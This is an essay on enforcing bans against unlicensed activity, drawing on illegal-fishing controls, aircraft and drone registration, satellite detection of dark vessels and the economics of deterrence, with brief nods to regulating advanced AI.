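The scheme shifts the burden of proof away from customs officers. An officer with a container of frozen fillets could never show that a particular ship had caught them illegally, but now only has to notice that the papers are missing. CCAMLR has also used the scheme's records to identify countries outside the organisation that import toothfish, and has asked them to take part.

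Port controls work because a ship in harbour is on the port state's territory, where local officials can inspect it even if the flag state objects. The Port State Measures Agreement, in force since 2016, requires its 84 parties to carry out such checks. A foreign fishing vessel must ask permission before it arrives and declare its catch and licences. If the port state has enough evidence that the vessel has fished illegally, it must refuse entry or let the vessel in only for inspection. If such a vessel is already in port, it may not unload, refuel or take on supplies, except in an emergency.

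It is unclear how much illegal fishing the agreement has prevented. Le Billon and colleagues list port controls among the measures whose effectiveness needs more research. They report that ships from countries with weak controls on corruption, which have a disproportionate share of illegal fishing, seldom visit countries that have ratified the agreement. The inspections may have deterred those ships, or their owners may just use other ports. Even pushing ships to other ports has some value, because a long detour to a corrupt port uses fuel and takes time away from fishing.

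### Patagonian toothfish

The best evidence that these measures can work comes from the Patagonian toothfish, a deep-water fish that restaurants often sell as Chilean sea bass. Boats began catching it on long lines of baited hooks in the Southern Ocean in the late 1980s, and CCAMLR heard the first reports of illegal catches in 1993. By 1997 the illegal catch had reached about 35,000 tonnes a year. Österblom and Bodin estimate that this was four times the licensed quota and worth more than $150 million. The hooks also drowned seabirds. CCAMLR's scientists warned that year that several albatross species would probably collapse and that the toothfish might too.

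The response also included patrols and arrests at sea. CCAMLR's *Elimination of IUU fishing and the world’s first catch document scheme* records that France and Australia arrested 18 vessels around their sub-Antarctic islands between 1997 and 1999, the same years in which CCAMLR created its blacklist and its catch documents. In 2003 an Australian patrol found the Viarsa 1 fishing near Heard Island and chased it for 7,200 kilometres, with help from other CCAMLR members, before a boarding party stopped it in the South Atlantic. The arrest was lawful because the chase had begun in Australian waters, but an Australian jury later acquitted the Viarsa 1's officers.

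The illegal catch fell by roughly 90% or more after these measures, according to Österblom and Bodin, whose data run to 2009. The Coalition of Legal Toothfish Operators (COLTO), the licensed companies' trade body, estimates that the illegal catch has averaged less than 250 tonnes a year since 2016, which would be more than 99% below the 1997 peak. But that is an industry figure, and CCAMLR has published no official estimates since 2011 because its scientists no longer trusted the method.

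The illegal boats left even though toothfish became more valuable. The price rose from about $5 a kilogram in the mid-1990s to about $30 today, so a poacher who could sell a load at the full price would now earn about six times as much for it. Depletion of the best grounds may explain some of the decline in illegal fishing, since the poachers had started on stocks that nobody had fished before, but licensed catches in the same ocean stayed broadly stable.

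It is harder to say which measure did the most, because they were introduced almost together. When Österblom and Bodin asked the organisations involved, 31 of 45 respondents rated the catch documents critical to success, 21 said the same of the vessel list, and nobody called either unimportant. Many respondents had helped to design or run the schemes, so their answers are informed but hardly neutral. Australia also spent $270 million on armed patrols in and beyond its sub-Antarctic waters. The toothfish record therefore supports combining market closure with arrests at sea, but it cannot show what market closure would have done alone.

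### Who did the work

Österblom and Bodin identified 117 organisations, from six continents, that had worked to reduce illegal fishing in the Southern Ocean. About half were government agencies, a quarter were fishing organisations and 18 were campaign groups. The researchers asked each organisation which others it worked with to find ships, trace trade and make policy. CCAMLR's small secretariat was at the centre of all three networks, and respondents rated it the most important organisation. They rated COLTO second, ahead of every government. Only 42 organisations replied, and few of those were fishing companies, so the data on who worked with whom is less reliable for the industry.

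Licensed fishers had good reason to help, because every tonne that poachers took threatened the stock and therefore the next year's quota. Over a short period, the companies spent about $2 million investigating their illegal rivals, and they had contacts in the trade that no government could match. Österblom and Folke (2013), in *Emergence of global adaptive governance for stewardship of regional marine resources*, trace how this alliance formed over 15 years. In 1997, a Tasmanian conservation group set up an investigation unit called ISOFISH with money from licensed toothfish companies and the Australian government. ISOFISH connected campaigners and fishing companies that had worked apart, and COLTO later gave the industry a link to CCAMLR.

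The documents also helped countries cooperate, apart from any fish they stopped. A former head of a national delegation told Österblom and Bodin that the scheme gave countries a common platform for discussion. Österblom and Sumaila (2011), in *Toothfish crises, actor diversity and the emergence of compliance mechanisms*, found that a series of crises between 1995 and 2009 also created openings for change.

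### The pursuit of the Thunder

According to COLTO, five to ten illegal vessels still kept fishing for a period, using loopholes in the rules for the high seas. One of them was the Thunder, which CCAMLR had blacklisted in 2006. It fished for another eight years under a series of names and flags, and INTERPOL estimates that it earned its owners more than $60 million.

In December 2014 Sea Shepherd, a campaign group with its own ships, found the fishing vessel Thunder in the Southern Ocean. The group had no power to board or arrest, so one of its ships followed the Thunder for 110 days and made its position public. A second ship hauled up the gillnets the Thunder's crew had left behind, to use as evidence. While it was being followed, the Thunder could not fish, nor could it enter a port unnoticed. Nigeria removed the Thunder from its ship register during the chase, which left the vessel stateless.

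The Thunder sank off São Tomé and Príncipe, in West Africa, in April 2015. Its hatches were open, and the crew had almost certainly sunk it on purpose. Sea Shepherd rescued everyone aboard, and a local court convicted the captain and two other officers and fined them more than €15 million. INTERPOL had meanwhile issued notices asking police forces for information about the remaining ships. COLTO reports that all of those ships have now been arrested or have sunk.

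Eight years of profit after a blacklisting suggests that blacklists are weak, but the earlier measures did make the last stage feasible. By 2014 they had left few enough illegal ships for a private group to follow one by one, which would have been impossible in 1997.

### The European Union's yellow and red cards

CCAMLR's documents cover only toothfish. The European Union, one of the world's largest seafood importers, extended the idea to nearly all wild-caught sea fish with a 2008 regulation that took effect in 2010. Each consignment needs a catch certificate validated by the flag state, but a government can validate certificates for ships it never checks.

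The card system is meant to deal with such governments. The European Commission first holds informal talks with a country it thinks is failing to control its fleet, ports or fish trade. If the talks fail, it issues a yellow card, a formal warning that lists the reforms it wants but leaves trade open. A country that still fails to reform can get a red card, and EU members then ban imports of fish caught by its ships. Sri Lanka lost access in early 2015 and regained it in 2016 after tightening its controls. Because the ban affects a country's whole fishing industry, even its honest members have a reason to press their government for enforcement.

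Thailand is the best-known case. It was one of the world's biggest seafood exporters when the Commission gave it a yellow card in April 2015, and sales worth hundreds of millions of euros a year were at stake. Within months the government replaced a fisheries law dating from 1947. It required tracking devices on larger commercial boats and set up centres to inspect boats leaving and returning to port. In 2016 Thailand joined the Port State Measures Agreement. The Commission lifted the card in January 2019.

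The threat clearly helped to change Thai law, but Thailand was also under other pressure to reform. Journalists had exposed forced labour on Thai boats, and the United States had downgraded the country in its annual report on human trafficking. Thailand's military government could also legislate by decree, which few governments facing a yellow card can do. The reforms may not last. In December 2024, almost six years after the card was lifted, the lower house of parliament voted to relax several of them, including restrictions on transferring catch at sea.

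It is also easier to count new laws than to measure illegal fishing, and there is no estimate of the Thai illegal catch before and after the card comparable to the toothfish figures. Globally, Le Billon and colleagues say only that the decline in unreported catch could reflect the growing effectiveness of trade measures such as the cards. They add that these measures mostly target developing countries, and that large companies with distant-water fleets can escape the controls or cope with them better, sometimes by fraud. South Korea and Taiwan, which have two of the five largest such fleets, did receive yellow cards, but China, which has the largest, had not received one by the end of 2025.

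### Cutting off subsidies

A newer measure targets the illegal fleet's subsidies rather than its sales. Many governments subsidise fishing, for example by paying for fuel or new boats, which can make a voyage profitable when the catch alone would not. The World Trade Organization's Agreement on Fisheries Subsidies, adopted in 2022 and in force since 15 September 2025, forbids subsidies to any vessel or operator that the responsible authorities have found to have fished illegally. It also forbids subsidies for fishing overfished stocks, with some exceptions, and for fishing on the unregulated high seas.

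The agreement is still at the reporting stage. WTO's *Members review 34 notifications, share experiences at Fisheries Subsidies Committee* (2026) describes the first review of members' reports, on 29 October 2026. Only 28 members had submitted reports. Eleven, including China, had supplied lists of vessels and operators found to have fished illegally. Since the ban on subsidies depends on such findings, a government that never investigates its own fleet may have to withdraw few subsidies.

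India accepted the agreement in July 2026. As IANS's *India's WTO fisheries ratification a pragmatic step* (2026) explains, the present text leaves out the larger subsidies that lead to overfishing in general, such as those for fuel and boatbuilding. Full negotiations on these should restart in 2027. Distant-water fleets are likely to be a major issue, according to Trade β Blog's *Chair calls for WTO fish subsidy talks to be more concrete* (2026). The agreement lapses four years after taking effect unless members have agreed on fuller rules or decide to keep it.

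### How illegal fish reaches the shops

The simplest way to get around a catch document is to put false information on it. In the first years of the toothfish scheme, captains reported large catches from a part of the Indian Ocean just outside CCAMLR's waters. Scientists doubted that so many toothfish lived there. Most likely, the boats had caught the fish illegally further south and entered a false location on genuine documents.

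Paper certificates also allowed fraud on the importer's side. A trader could present the same certificate in Spain and again in Germany without either customs office knowing. The EU responded with a shared database called CATCH, which the European Commission says will help officials detect fraudulent certificates and will prevent traders from using one certificate for several consignments. EU importers have had to use it since 10 January 2026, but exporting countries may still issue paper certificates (European Commission, 2024), and importers then copy the details into the system. CATCH can detect a duplicate certificate but not a false statement signed by an official abroad.

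The change has been hard on lawful traders. China Daily, citing the Financial Times, reported that one importer had dozens of containers stuck at Rotterdam and 80-page certificates that exceeded the system's two-megabyte upload limit. Ohlemeier (2026), in *Survey*, reports that Alaskan exporters see CATCH as a significant trade barrier for legally caught fish. The EU kept accepting an older American certificate until 30 November, according to NOAA Fisheries' *European Union Certification Requirements*.

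In early December the Commission extended some of the transitional arrangements, with deadlines running into 2027. An industry association responded that some of the required information does not match how legitimate fisheries work, so the rules could encourage inaccurate reporting (Ohlemeier, 2026, *Seafood Europe Welcomes CATCH Extension But Warns Structural Issues Remain*). The association has an interest in lighter rules, but its concern is reasonable, because false entries become harder to spot if honest traders also have to invent entries to get their containers released.

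For common species, mixing illegal fish into legal catch is a bigger problem than forgery. Tuna and white fish move in such large quantities that a crew can do this unnoticed. Much of this laundering happens at sea, aboard refrigerated cargo ships. Le Billon and colleagues cite evidence that boats suspected of illegal fishing are more likely to visit a strict port after meeting one of these ships, presumably because they have already offloaded the suspicious fish. The riskier cargo ships then tend to choose ports with little capacity to inspect them. Even in the western and central Pacific tuna fishery, among the most closely regulated in the world, researchers could not verify the vast majority of transfers from public data.

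Toothfish was easier to control because it is expensive, few companies catch it lawfully, and most of it goes to the United States, Japan and Europe, whose governments all belong to CCAMLR. Buyers of other illegal fish often don't ask where it came from. An estimated $2.4 billion of the $32 billion of seafood that the United States imported in 2019 was illegal. For Japan, an estimated 24 to 36% of wild-caught imports by weight were illegal. No estimate exists for China, which imported $22.5 billion of seafood. China also processes and re-exports about 3.1 million tonnes of foreign catch a year, so even a careful importer elsewhere may be buying fish that has already changed hands several times.

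## The case for registration and tracking, from aircraft and ships

A port official can turn away a blacklisted trawler only if she can identify it, and the Thunder fished for eight years under changing names. Supporters of registration want ships and aircraft to be identifiable long before they reach an inspector. If every lawful ship and aircraft has a permanent number and broadcasts it, any that don't should stand out.

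Operators who turn off their signals to avoid detection stand out more when more lawful operators broadcast. Suppose there are 10,000 boats, and 100 of them are fishing illegally with their signals off. If 99% of the lawful boats broadcast, only 99 lawful boats are silent, so an inspector who boards silent boats finds an offender about half the time. If only a quarter of the lawful boats broadcast, more than 7,400 of them are silent, and about one boarding in 75 finds an offender. Civil aviation is close to the first case, and fishing is closer to the second.

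### How an aircraft gets its identity

An aircraft has the nationality of the country that registers it. The Chicago Convention requires a mark, which begins with that country's code, such as N for the United States or T7 for San Marino. On international flights the crew must carry the certificate of registration, a certificate of airworthiness and their own licences, and officials may inspect these wherever the aircraft lands.

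An aircraft is identified by its transponder, a radio that answers radar signals with a code and the aircraft's altitude. Newer models also broadcast the aircraft's position about once a second, along with an address assigned by the country of registration. Anyone with a cheap receiver can pick up these broadcasts, and public flight-tracking websites combine them. If a pilot switches the transponder off, ordinary radar may still detect the aircraft but can't identify it.

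Businesses do some of the checking too. Airports need a registration mark to bill for landing fees, lenders want to know that the seller owns the aircraft, and an insurer may refuse to pay if the aircraft was not certified as fit to fly or the pilot lacked the right licence. An airline could hardly operate without these services, but a smuggler with a dirt airstrip and drums of fuel needs none of them, so governments resort to intercepting drug flights.

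### What the American register doesn't check

The American register is the world's largest, with about 300,000 civil aircraft. GAO's *FAA Needs to Better Prevent, Detect, and Respond to Fraud and Abuse* (2020) found that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) mostly took applicants at their word. To register an aircraft for three years, an owner sent in a form, a bill of sale or similar document, and $5, a fee unchanged since 1964. Staff checked that the papers were complete and consistent, but did not verify the applicant's identity or ask for a date of birth.

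In a 2017 case, an applicant registered an aircraft to a company whose two members were a victim of identity theft and "John Doe". The registration stood for about a year, until agents investigating American aircraft abroad contacted the victim, who had never owned a plane. In another case, a broker used forged signatures to register other people's aircraft, then pledged 22 of them to a bank as security. One of the owners could not fly his plane for two years.

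Even an accurate entry may not identify the person who controls the aircraft. The register lists owners, not operators, and the owner may be a company or a trust. Foreigners who don't live in the United States generally cannot register an aircraft there in their own names, but they can place it in a trust run by an American. GAO counted about 3,300 aircraft in such trusts and about 2,300 that probably belonged to shell companies. Both arrangements are legal and often have ordinary business purposes. But the FAA stored the trust agreements as scanned images, so nobody could search them all for a particular name.

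GAO's auditors looked for suspicious registrations themselves, using five warning signs, such as a link to sanctions or an address belonging to an agent who accepts legal papers for other companies. Over 17,000 registrations, nearly 6% of the total, had at least one sign, but only about 140 had three or more. GAO stressed that the signs did not prove fraud, and most of these owners were probably doing nothing wrong.

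The FAA revoked just 51 registrations between 2010 and 2018. One company, which was not validly incorporated, received more than 40 of the enforcement actions. The agency usually tells owners that they are under investigation and lets them correct the problem, which is reasonable when an owner has forgotten to file a form. But FAA agents told GAO that this approach may also teach criminals how to avoid enforcement.

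Stricter checks on applicants would not stop cloning, in which someone paints the number of a properly registered aircraft onto a different one. To catch a clone, an official has to notice that the same number seems to be in use in two places at once, or compare the aircraft with its papers.

### Better checks, less public information

The FAA has improved the system since GAO's report, introducing an online registry in December 2022 that uses an outside service to verify applicants. But the registry permanently saves little beyond a person's name, address and statement of citizenship. According to GAO's *Risks Remain from Efforts to Obscure Ownership Information* (2024), 12 of GAO's 15 recommendations were still open in April 2024. GAO considered four complete by December 2025, so the FAA had completed only one more in about 20 months.

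The main step still outstanding is a rule to collect and verify more identity information. In 1988, Congress first told the FAA to require driver's licence and tax numbers. The agency proposed a rule in 1990 but withdrew it in 2005, saying it would burden owners and that law enforcement did not need the information. In 2024, Congress ordered the agency to carry out GAO's recommendations, but the new rule was still under internal review at the end of 2025.

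Meanwhile, other changes have made it harder to find out who owns an aircraft. The FAA extended registrations from three years to seven, as Congress had required, although GAO had warned that less frequent renewals could make the data less accurate. Since March 2025, owners have been able to hide their names and addresses from the FAA's public websites, which business aviation groups had requested on security grounds (AIN, 2025, *FAA Allows Owners To Shield Registration Details*). In August 2026, the Treasury finalized a rule that exempts American companies, including those set up to hold aircraft, from reporting their real owners to the government (Ryan, 2026, *Treasury Ends Reporting Requirement For U.S. Aircraft LLCs*).

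Hiding this information can make fraud harder to catch, because outsiders sometimes notice it before an authority does. CAA San Marino, the country's aviation authority, used two public tracking websites to follow two airliners bearing San Marino registration marks. Neither aircraft had ever been on its register, according to *Fraudulent San Marino (T7) registration mark*, its notice to the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that oversees the Chicago Convention.

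### Borrowed nationalities

Five Boeing 777s reached Iran in July 2025 on temporary registrations from Madagascar, although they had never been there. The jets had once belonged to Singapore Airlines and had been parked in China. Investigators in Madagascar believe the registrations allowed them to cross international airspace on their way to Mahan Air, an Iranian airline under American sanctions. New Vision's *How five Boeing 777s linked Madagascar's power elite to Iran* (2026) reports that the authorities are prosecuting 28 people, including the former head of Madagascar's civil aviation authority.

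Whether anyone forged the registrations is disputed. Madagascar's previous government accused the company that had applied for them of falsifying the papers. The aviation authority now has new leaders and has joined the case as a civil party. Its lawyer finds the accusation unconvincing and says the decision came from very high up (allAfrica's *Madagascar* (2026)). The dispute matters for prevention because a foreign controller could detect a forgery by asking Madagascar to confirm the registration, but could not detect a problem this way if Madagascar's own officials had approved it.

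Some aircraft broadcast a false identity. *Mystery Flight From Rome to Tehran Puts Aircraft Tracking Deception* (Cenciotti, 2026) describes a business jet that flew from Rome to Tehran on 3 November 2026 under what seems to have been a fictitious identity. Enthusiasts could follow the plane on public trackers without knowing whose it was.

Russia broke the registration rules openly. After invading Ukraine in 2022, it let its airlines put leased foreign aircraft on the Russian register, although the Chicago Convention forbids registration in two countries at once. Close to 500 aircraft are thought to have moved, according to HSToday. The leasing companies knew which aircraft they had lost and roughly where they were, but could not recover most of them while Russia refused to cooperate. ICAO's assembly received a working paper that called for members to condemn the breaches, and Russia lost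 its seat on the organisation's council that autumn, but its airlines kept flying the planes.

### Unlicensed charter flights

An aircraft can be properly registered even if the business flying it is unlicensed. In the United States, a company that flies paying passengers on demand generally needs an operating certificate as well as a registered aircraft and a licensed pilot. Certificate holders must follow stricter rules on training, rest and maintenance. Operators without a certificate can charge less, and their passengers may never learn that they lack one.

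In October 2026 the FAA proposed a $351,000 penalty against Creamer Pilot Services, an Arkansas company that it accuses of making 37 unauthorised passenger flights (Mion, 2026, *FAA proposes $350K fine against charter company over unauthorized flights*). That is about $9,500 a flight. The same week, Hooke (2026, *FAA*) reported the agency's allegation that ExcelAire, a long-established Long Island charter company, had accepted $180,000 for two unauthorised flights. The companies may fly very different aircraft, but a $9,500 penalty would not deter anyone who could earn $90,000 from a flight.

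Tracking does little to expose unlicensed charter flights because they look normal. The footballer Emiliano Sala died in January 2019 when a small plane carrying him from Nantes to Cardiff crashed into the English Channel. The plane was registered in the United States through a trust, and air traffic controllers had been in contact with the pilot. The pilot had no licence to carry paying passengers, and a British court later sentenced the man who had arranged the flight to 18 months in prison. Radar could not have shown that money had changed hands. Investigators need invoices, messages or a witness to establish that, and operators may disguise the fare as a lease payment or a share of the fuel cost.

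### Small drones

Drones are harder to register than planes because there are so many of them and their owners don't need an airport, mechanic or lender. In December 2015 the FAA began requiring hobbyists to register drones weighing more than 250 grams. Each owner paid $5 and received one number to mark on all their drones.

John Taylor, a hobbyist, challenged the FAA's registration rule in court. Congress had told the agency in 2012 not to make new rules for model aircraft, and in May 2017 a federal appeals court held that the registration rule broke that law. More than 820,000 people had registered by then. Congress restored the requirement that December.

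A number on a drone's casing is useful mainly after a crash. The FAA therefore issued a second rule in January 2021, requiring most drones to broadcast an identifying number, their position and the position of the operator or take-off point. Anyone nearby with a suitable phone app can receive this signal, called Remote ID, but only the FAA can link the number to a registered owner. The rule applied from September 2023, but operators who could not equip their drones in time had until March 2024 (Unmanned Airspace's *GAO calls for action to improve drone identification in the national airspace*).

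Reliable figures on compliance are scarce. The FAA estimated the recreational fleet at about 1.7 million drones, but that figure cannot be compared with the number of registered hobbyists because one person may own several drones. A register also omits people who never signed up. Remote ID receivers likewise detect only the drones that comply, and finding the others takes radar, cameras or a sensor that detects the radio link to the controller.

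Police made little use of Remote ID at first. The local, state and tribal forces interviewed for GAO's *Actions Needed to Better Support Remote Identification in the National Airspace* (2024) knew little about it, and the FAA had few resources to help them. Locating a drone's operator is one of their biggest problems, but according to GAO, a force may lack the equipment to read the drone's signal. In late 2024, while people across the north-eastern states were reporting mysterious drones, Fox News found that local police still did not have the access to the registration database that the FAA had promised them. An executive order in June 2025 called for automated access. The slow start was more an administrative failure than a technical one, because the drones were already broadcasting the information the police lacked.

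### Finding ships that don't broadcast

Ships have a counterpart to the aircraft transponder, the Automatic Identification System (AIS), which broadcasts a vessel's identity, position and course by radio. International rules require it on large merchant ships, but most fishing vessels need it only if their own government requires it. Some governments instead require a tracking device whose data they do not share. A vessel that is "dark", meaning it does not broadcast on AIS, may therefore be operating lawfully.

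Radar satellites can find these vessels, even at night or through cloud. They send microwave pulses towards the sea and record the echoes. Calm water reflects most of each pulse away from the satellite, while a metal hull sends a strong echo back, so a ship appears as a bright spot. Software picks out the spots, estimates the length of each vessel, and removes oil platforms and wind turbines, which stay in the same place from one image to the next.

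Researchers then work out where each broadcasting ship was when the satellite took the image. A ship's last message may be several minutes old, and a ship travelling at 10 knots moves about 300 metres a minute, so they estimate its position from the messages before and after the image. They also have to correct for radar showing moving ships slightly out of place. If a broadcasting ship of about the right size was close enough to a spot in the image, the software pairs the two. Any unpaired spot is probably a dark vessel.

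*Satellite mapping reveals extensive industrial activity at sea* (Paolo, Kroodsma and colleagues, 2024) compares satellite images from 2017 to 2021 with public tracking data for the coastal waters where most industrial activity takes place. It estimates that 72 to 76% of industrial fishing vessels and 21 to 30% of transport and energy vessels did not appear in the tracking data. The method misses most boats shorter than about 15 metres, and it relies on a model to estimate which vessels are fishing boats from clues such as their length and the depth of the water.

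AIS data had also misrepresented where fishing takes place. Radar showed about seven fishing vessels in Asian waters for every one in European waters, but the AIS broadcasts had suggested similar amounts of fishing in both. European boats were overrepresented in the broadcasts because the EU requires AIS on fishing vessels longer than 15 metres. An inspector who relied on the broadcasts would have spent too much time on the best-regulated fleets.

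About three quarters of the world's industrial fishing vessels are missing from public tracking systems, so a boat's failure to broadcast is weak evidence of an offence. It is stronger evidence where the law requires every boat to broadcast, or where no boat should be present at all.

### The hidden fleet off North Korea

Park, Lee and colleagues (2020) studied waters of the second kind in *Illuminating dark fishing fleets in North Korea*. UN sanctions adopted in 2017 barred North Korea from selling fishing rights to foreign boats. A Chinese boat fishing there would therefore be breaking the sanctions if it had North Korea's permission, and fishing without a licence if it did not.

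The team combined four kinds of satellite data because none was enough alone. AIS tracked the few boats that broadcast their positions, and radar showed how many large vessels were present. High-resolution photographs showed trawlers working in pairs with a net between them. Night images picked up boats that use powerful lamps to attract squid, and the brightest of these were much brighter than North Korean boats. The AIS tracks led back to Chinese ports, and South Korean inspections of passing vessels also suggested that the boats came from China.

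Researchers counted at least 796 pair trawlers and 108 lighting vessels of Chinese origin in 2017, and at least 588 trawlers and 130 lighting vessels in 2018. In those two years the fleet caught an estimated 164,000 tonnes of squid worth more than $440 million, roughly as much as Japan and South Korea combined. About 3,000 small North Korean boats, apparently pushed out of their own grounds, fished in Russian waters in 2018, mostly illegally.

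This is probably the strongest demonstration of what satellites can do against an illegal fleet. Even here, the researchers established where the fleet came from but not who owned each boat. A prosecutor would have needed names and evidence that persuaded China, whose courts had authority over most of the owners.

### Two verdicts on protected areas

Two papers published in *Science* in July 2025 used satellite radar to look for industrial fishing in marine protected areas, and their findings appear to conflict. *Global patterns and drivers of untracked industrial fishing in coastal marine protected areas*, by Seguin, Le Manach and colleagues, found it common. *Little-to-no industrial fishing occurs in fully and highly protected marine areas*, by Raynor, Orofino and colleagues, found it rare.

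| | Seguin and colleagues | Raynor and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Areas studied | About 6,000 coastal protected areas of all kinds | 1,380 areas where the law bans industrial fishing |
| Industrial fishing vessels | Present in 47% of areas | None detected in 78.5% of areas |
| Vessels missing from AIS | About two thirds | Almost 90% |

Most of the disagreement comes from the choice of areas. Many protected areas allow industrial fishing, so a trawler in one may not be breaking any rule. The areas that Raynor and colleagues studied had roughly one vessel per 20,000 square kilometres, about a ninth of the density in unprotected waters. That suggests fishing bans work better than sceptics assume. But some governments have placed their strictest reserves in remote waters where few boats fished anyway, so the bans may not explain the whole difference. Seguin and colleagues found that an area's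 size and remoteness predicted the presence of fishing vessels better than its official protection category did.

According to the papers, AIS alone would have missed most of the vessels. Few boats enter a closed reserve, and most of those that do are not broadcasting AIS, as supporters of tracking would expect if offenders switch off their signals. But some of those boats may never have carried AIS, and others may just have been passing through.

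### Detection, attribution and proof

Radar can detect a boat or plane whose operator stays silent, but detection alone doesn't prove an offence. The authorities must also find out who controls the craft, which takes an accurate register or a slow search through ports, banks and shell companies. A prosecutor must then show what the operator did and that the operator had no permission. For example, the authorities could see and identify the plane that carried Sala, but the case against the organiser depended on the commercial arrangement. Similarly, a satellite image of an unregistered data centre wouldn't show what the chips inside were computing.

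Lawmakers can make violations easier to prove by banning conduct that is visible from outside. In a marine reserve open to some boats, an inspector has to show that a particular vessel used forbidden gear or lacked a permit. If the law bans all industrial vessels from stopping there, a vessel's track may be enough to prove a violation. But such a rule also bans some harmless conduct, such as stopping to repair an engine.

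A false flag is also easy to prove, because officials can ask the flag's country whether the ship is on its register. The International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency, listed 587 falsely flagged vessels in November 2026, up from 529 in April, and almost 40 countries have reported misuse of their flags (Ship & Bunker's *IMO Calls for Coordinated Action Against Fraudulent Ship Registries* (2026)). A ship with a false flag may count as stateless, which gives other countries' forces grounds to board it.

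European governments have used this against the tankers that carry Russian oil in defiance of sanctions. They boarded and detained about 13 in the first half of 2026. FleetLeaks' *Europe's Crackdown on False-Flagged Ships Yields Results* (2026) cites figures from the Centre for Research on Energy and Clean Air (CREA), a think tank, showing that the number of these tankers flying false flags fell from 101 in October 2025 to 45 at the end of June 2026. Some owners responded by getting a genuine flag. CREA's *Russian flag refuge* (2026) counts 107 vessels that joined Russia's own register between January 2025 and June 2026. These vessels now have valid identities that anyone can look up, but European navies can no longer board them for flying a false flag.

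## The case for seizure and punishment, from fishing patrols and drug flights

A satellite can locate a boat fishing without a licence, but the owner loses nothing until somebody acts. Supporters of seizure and punishment argue that people produce without a licence because it is profitable, so authorities should make it ruinous. This reasoning has led fisheries officers to burn and sink boats, and air forces to shoot down planes suspected of carrying drugs.

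### How much punishment is enough

The usual form of the argument comes from economics. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, first published in 1968, assumes that people commit an offence if they expect to gain more from it than from any other use of their time and money. Let Y be the offender's gain, f the punishment expressed in money, p the probability of conviction, and U how much the offender values a given sum. The expected value of the offence is p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y). For somebody who cares only about the average result, this simplifies to Y − p × f. That person expects to lose from the offence once p × f, the expected punishment, exceeds the gain.

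Such a person cares only about the chance of capture multiplied by the fine, so an authority could halve its patrols, double its fines and deter just as many people. Because patrols cost money and fines raise it, the cheapest policy in theory is to catch very few offenders and punish them very heavily. Becker observes that English-speaking countries tended to do this in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, combining harsh sentences with a low chance of capture.

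In the earlier fishing example, a voyage costs $1.5 million and brings back $2 million of fish, for a profit of $500,000. Patrols catch one such voyage in 20, and the fine is $200,000. The expected fine is therefore $10,000, or 2% of the profit, so the owner will keep sending the boat out. The table shows what happens if the authority raises the fine, or takes the catch and the boat as well. The boat is worth $3 million, and all the figures are invented.

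| Chance of capture | Penalty | Expected penalty | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $200,000 fine | $10,000 | $490,000 |
| 5% | $10 million fine | $500,000 | Zero |
| 5% | $200,000 fine, catch and boat | $260,000 | $240,000 |
| 10% | $200,000 fine, catch and boat | $520,000 | Loss of $20,000 |

The $10 million fine would work only if the authority could collect it. An owner who holds a $3 million boat through a shell company would abandon the boat rather than pay. Seizure avoids this problem because the patrol already has the boat, but it deters this owner only when the chance of capture rises to about one in ten.

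Real penalties have often been closer to those in the first row. *Global scope and economics of illegal fishing* (Sumaila, Alder and Keith, 2006) applied Becker's model to 16 boats that authorities had caught. It found that if patrols detected one offence in five, fines would have to rise 24-fold, on average, to make illegal fishing unprofitable. At that detection rate, illegal fishing carried an expected loss in only four of the 16 cases. At one in ten, it did so in only one case, a toothfish boat that Mauritius had fined $2.4 million for a catch worth $440,000.

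The 24-fold average is somewhat misleading because a few tiny fines pull it up. Russia fined one boat $690 for halibut worth about $119,000, and that fine would have had to be 185 times higher to make the fishing unprofitable. In half the cases, a sixfold increase would have been enough. Many governments could therefore have removed the profit with penalties a court might plausibly impose, if they caught one boat in five. Sumaila and colleagues thought the share caught was probably well below that for many of the cases.

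### Certainty and severity

Nagin concludes in *Deterrence*, a review of criminological research, that the certainty of being caught deters crime more effectively than the severity of the punishment. Becker's simplest formula instead treats equal percentage increases in the chance and severity of punishment as equally effective deterrents.

Some of the evidence comes from people who suddenly faced much harsher sentences. Under California's "three strikes" law, a third serious conviction could bring 25 years or more in prison. People with two such convictions had arrest rates about 20% lower than similar people with one, a modest effect for so large a threat. In Florida, young people did not noticeably cut back on crime when they turned 18 and came under the adult courts. Longer federal sentences for gun crimes in Richmond, Virginia, had no apparent effect on homicide.

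By contrast, a randomised trial found that people with overdue court fines were much more likely to pay if they faced an imminent spell in jail, even a short one. Nagin concludes that the first part of a punishment provides most of the deterrence and that lengthening an already long sentence adds little. If so, the 20-year maximum in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would deter little more than, say, ten years. Being caught still has to lead to an unpleasant punishment, or people won't fear it.

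Nagin suggests that arrest itself harms people because it can lose them friends and a job. This applies less well to the owner of a fishing fleet, whom the police may never identify. Sumaila and colleagues judged moral and social pressure to be very weak in the cases they studied. A company that calculates the profit on each voyage may behave more like Becker's offender than a teenager who steals cars does, so very large penalties might deter it. But such penalties are hard to collect, as the worked example shows.

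### Indonesia's campaign after 2014

Foreign boats had fished illegally in Indonesian waters for years, often while appearing to be legal. Some companies registered boats under local names to get subsidised fuel, while others understated the size of their boats or forged permits. Susi Pudjiastuti, who became fisheries minister in October 2014, set out to remove all the illegal foreign boats.

Her ministry stopped renewing the annual permits of foreign-owned and foreign-built vessels, so 1,132 of them lost the right to fish. It banned the transfer of catch at sea, to prevent laundering. It also burned, blew up or sank boats that patrols had seized, often in front of cameras. By the time Susi left office in October 2019, Indonesia had destroyed 556 boats, according to CSIS's *Legacies, Lessons, and Lobsters*.

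*Rapid and lasting gains from solving illegal fishing* (Cabral, Mayorga and Clemence, 2018) measured the effect using satellite images, Indonesia's boat register and the positions that foreign boats broadcast on AIS. The images covered 1,366 nights between April 2012 and December 2015, and software had picked out the bright lamps that many crews use to attract fish. With these images, the paper tested whether fewer boats appeared during the permit freeze than the season and the yearly trend would predict.

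| Data | What it measures | Change after the policies |
|---|---|---|
| Boat register | Boats over 30 gross tonnes | Down 27%, from 4,286 to 3,114 |
| Night images | Boats with bright lamps, of any nationality | Down 20% in the preferred estimate; range 20% to 50% |
| AIS | Hours fished by foreign boats | Down more than 90% |

The AIS figure is the most striking but also the easiest to doubt. A captain who feared losing his boat had good reason to switch off his transmitter, which would have made the boat appear to have left. But AIS was becoming more common at the time, so it probably missed more foreign fishing before 2014 than afterwards. Lamps are harder to hide, because a crew that turns them off catches less. The drop in the night images therefore suggests that many boats did leave, although the images cannot distinguish foreign boats from Indonesian ones.

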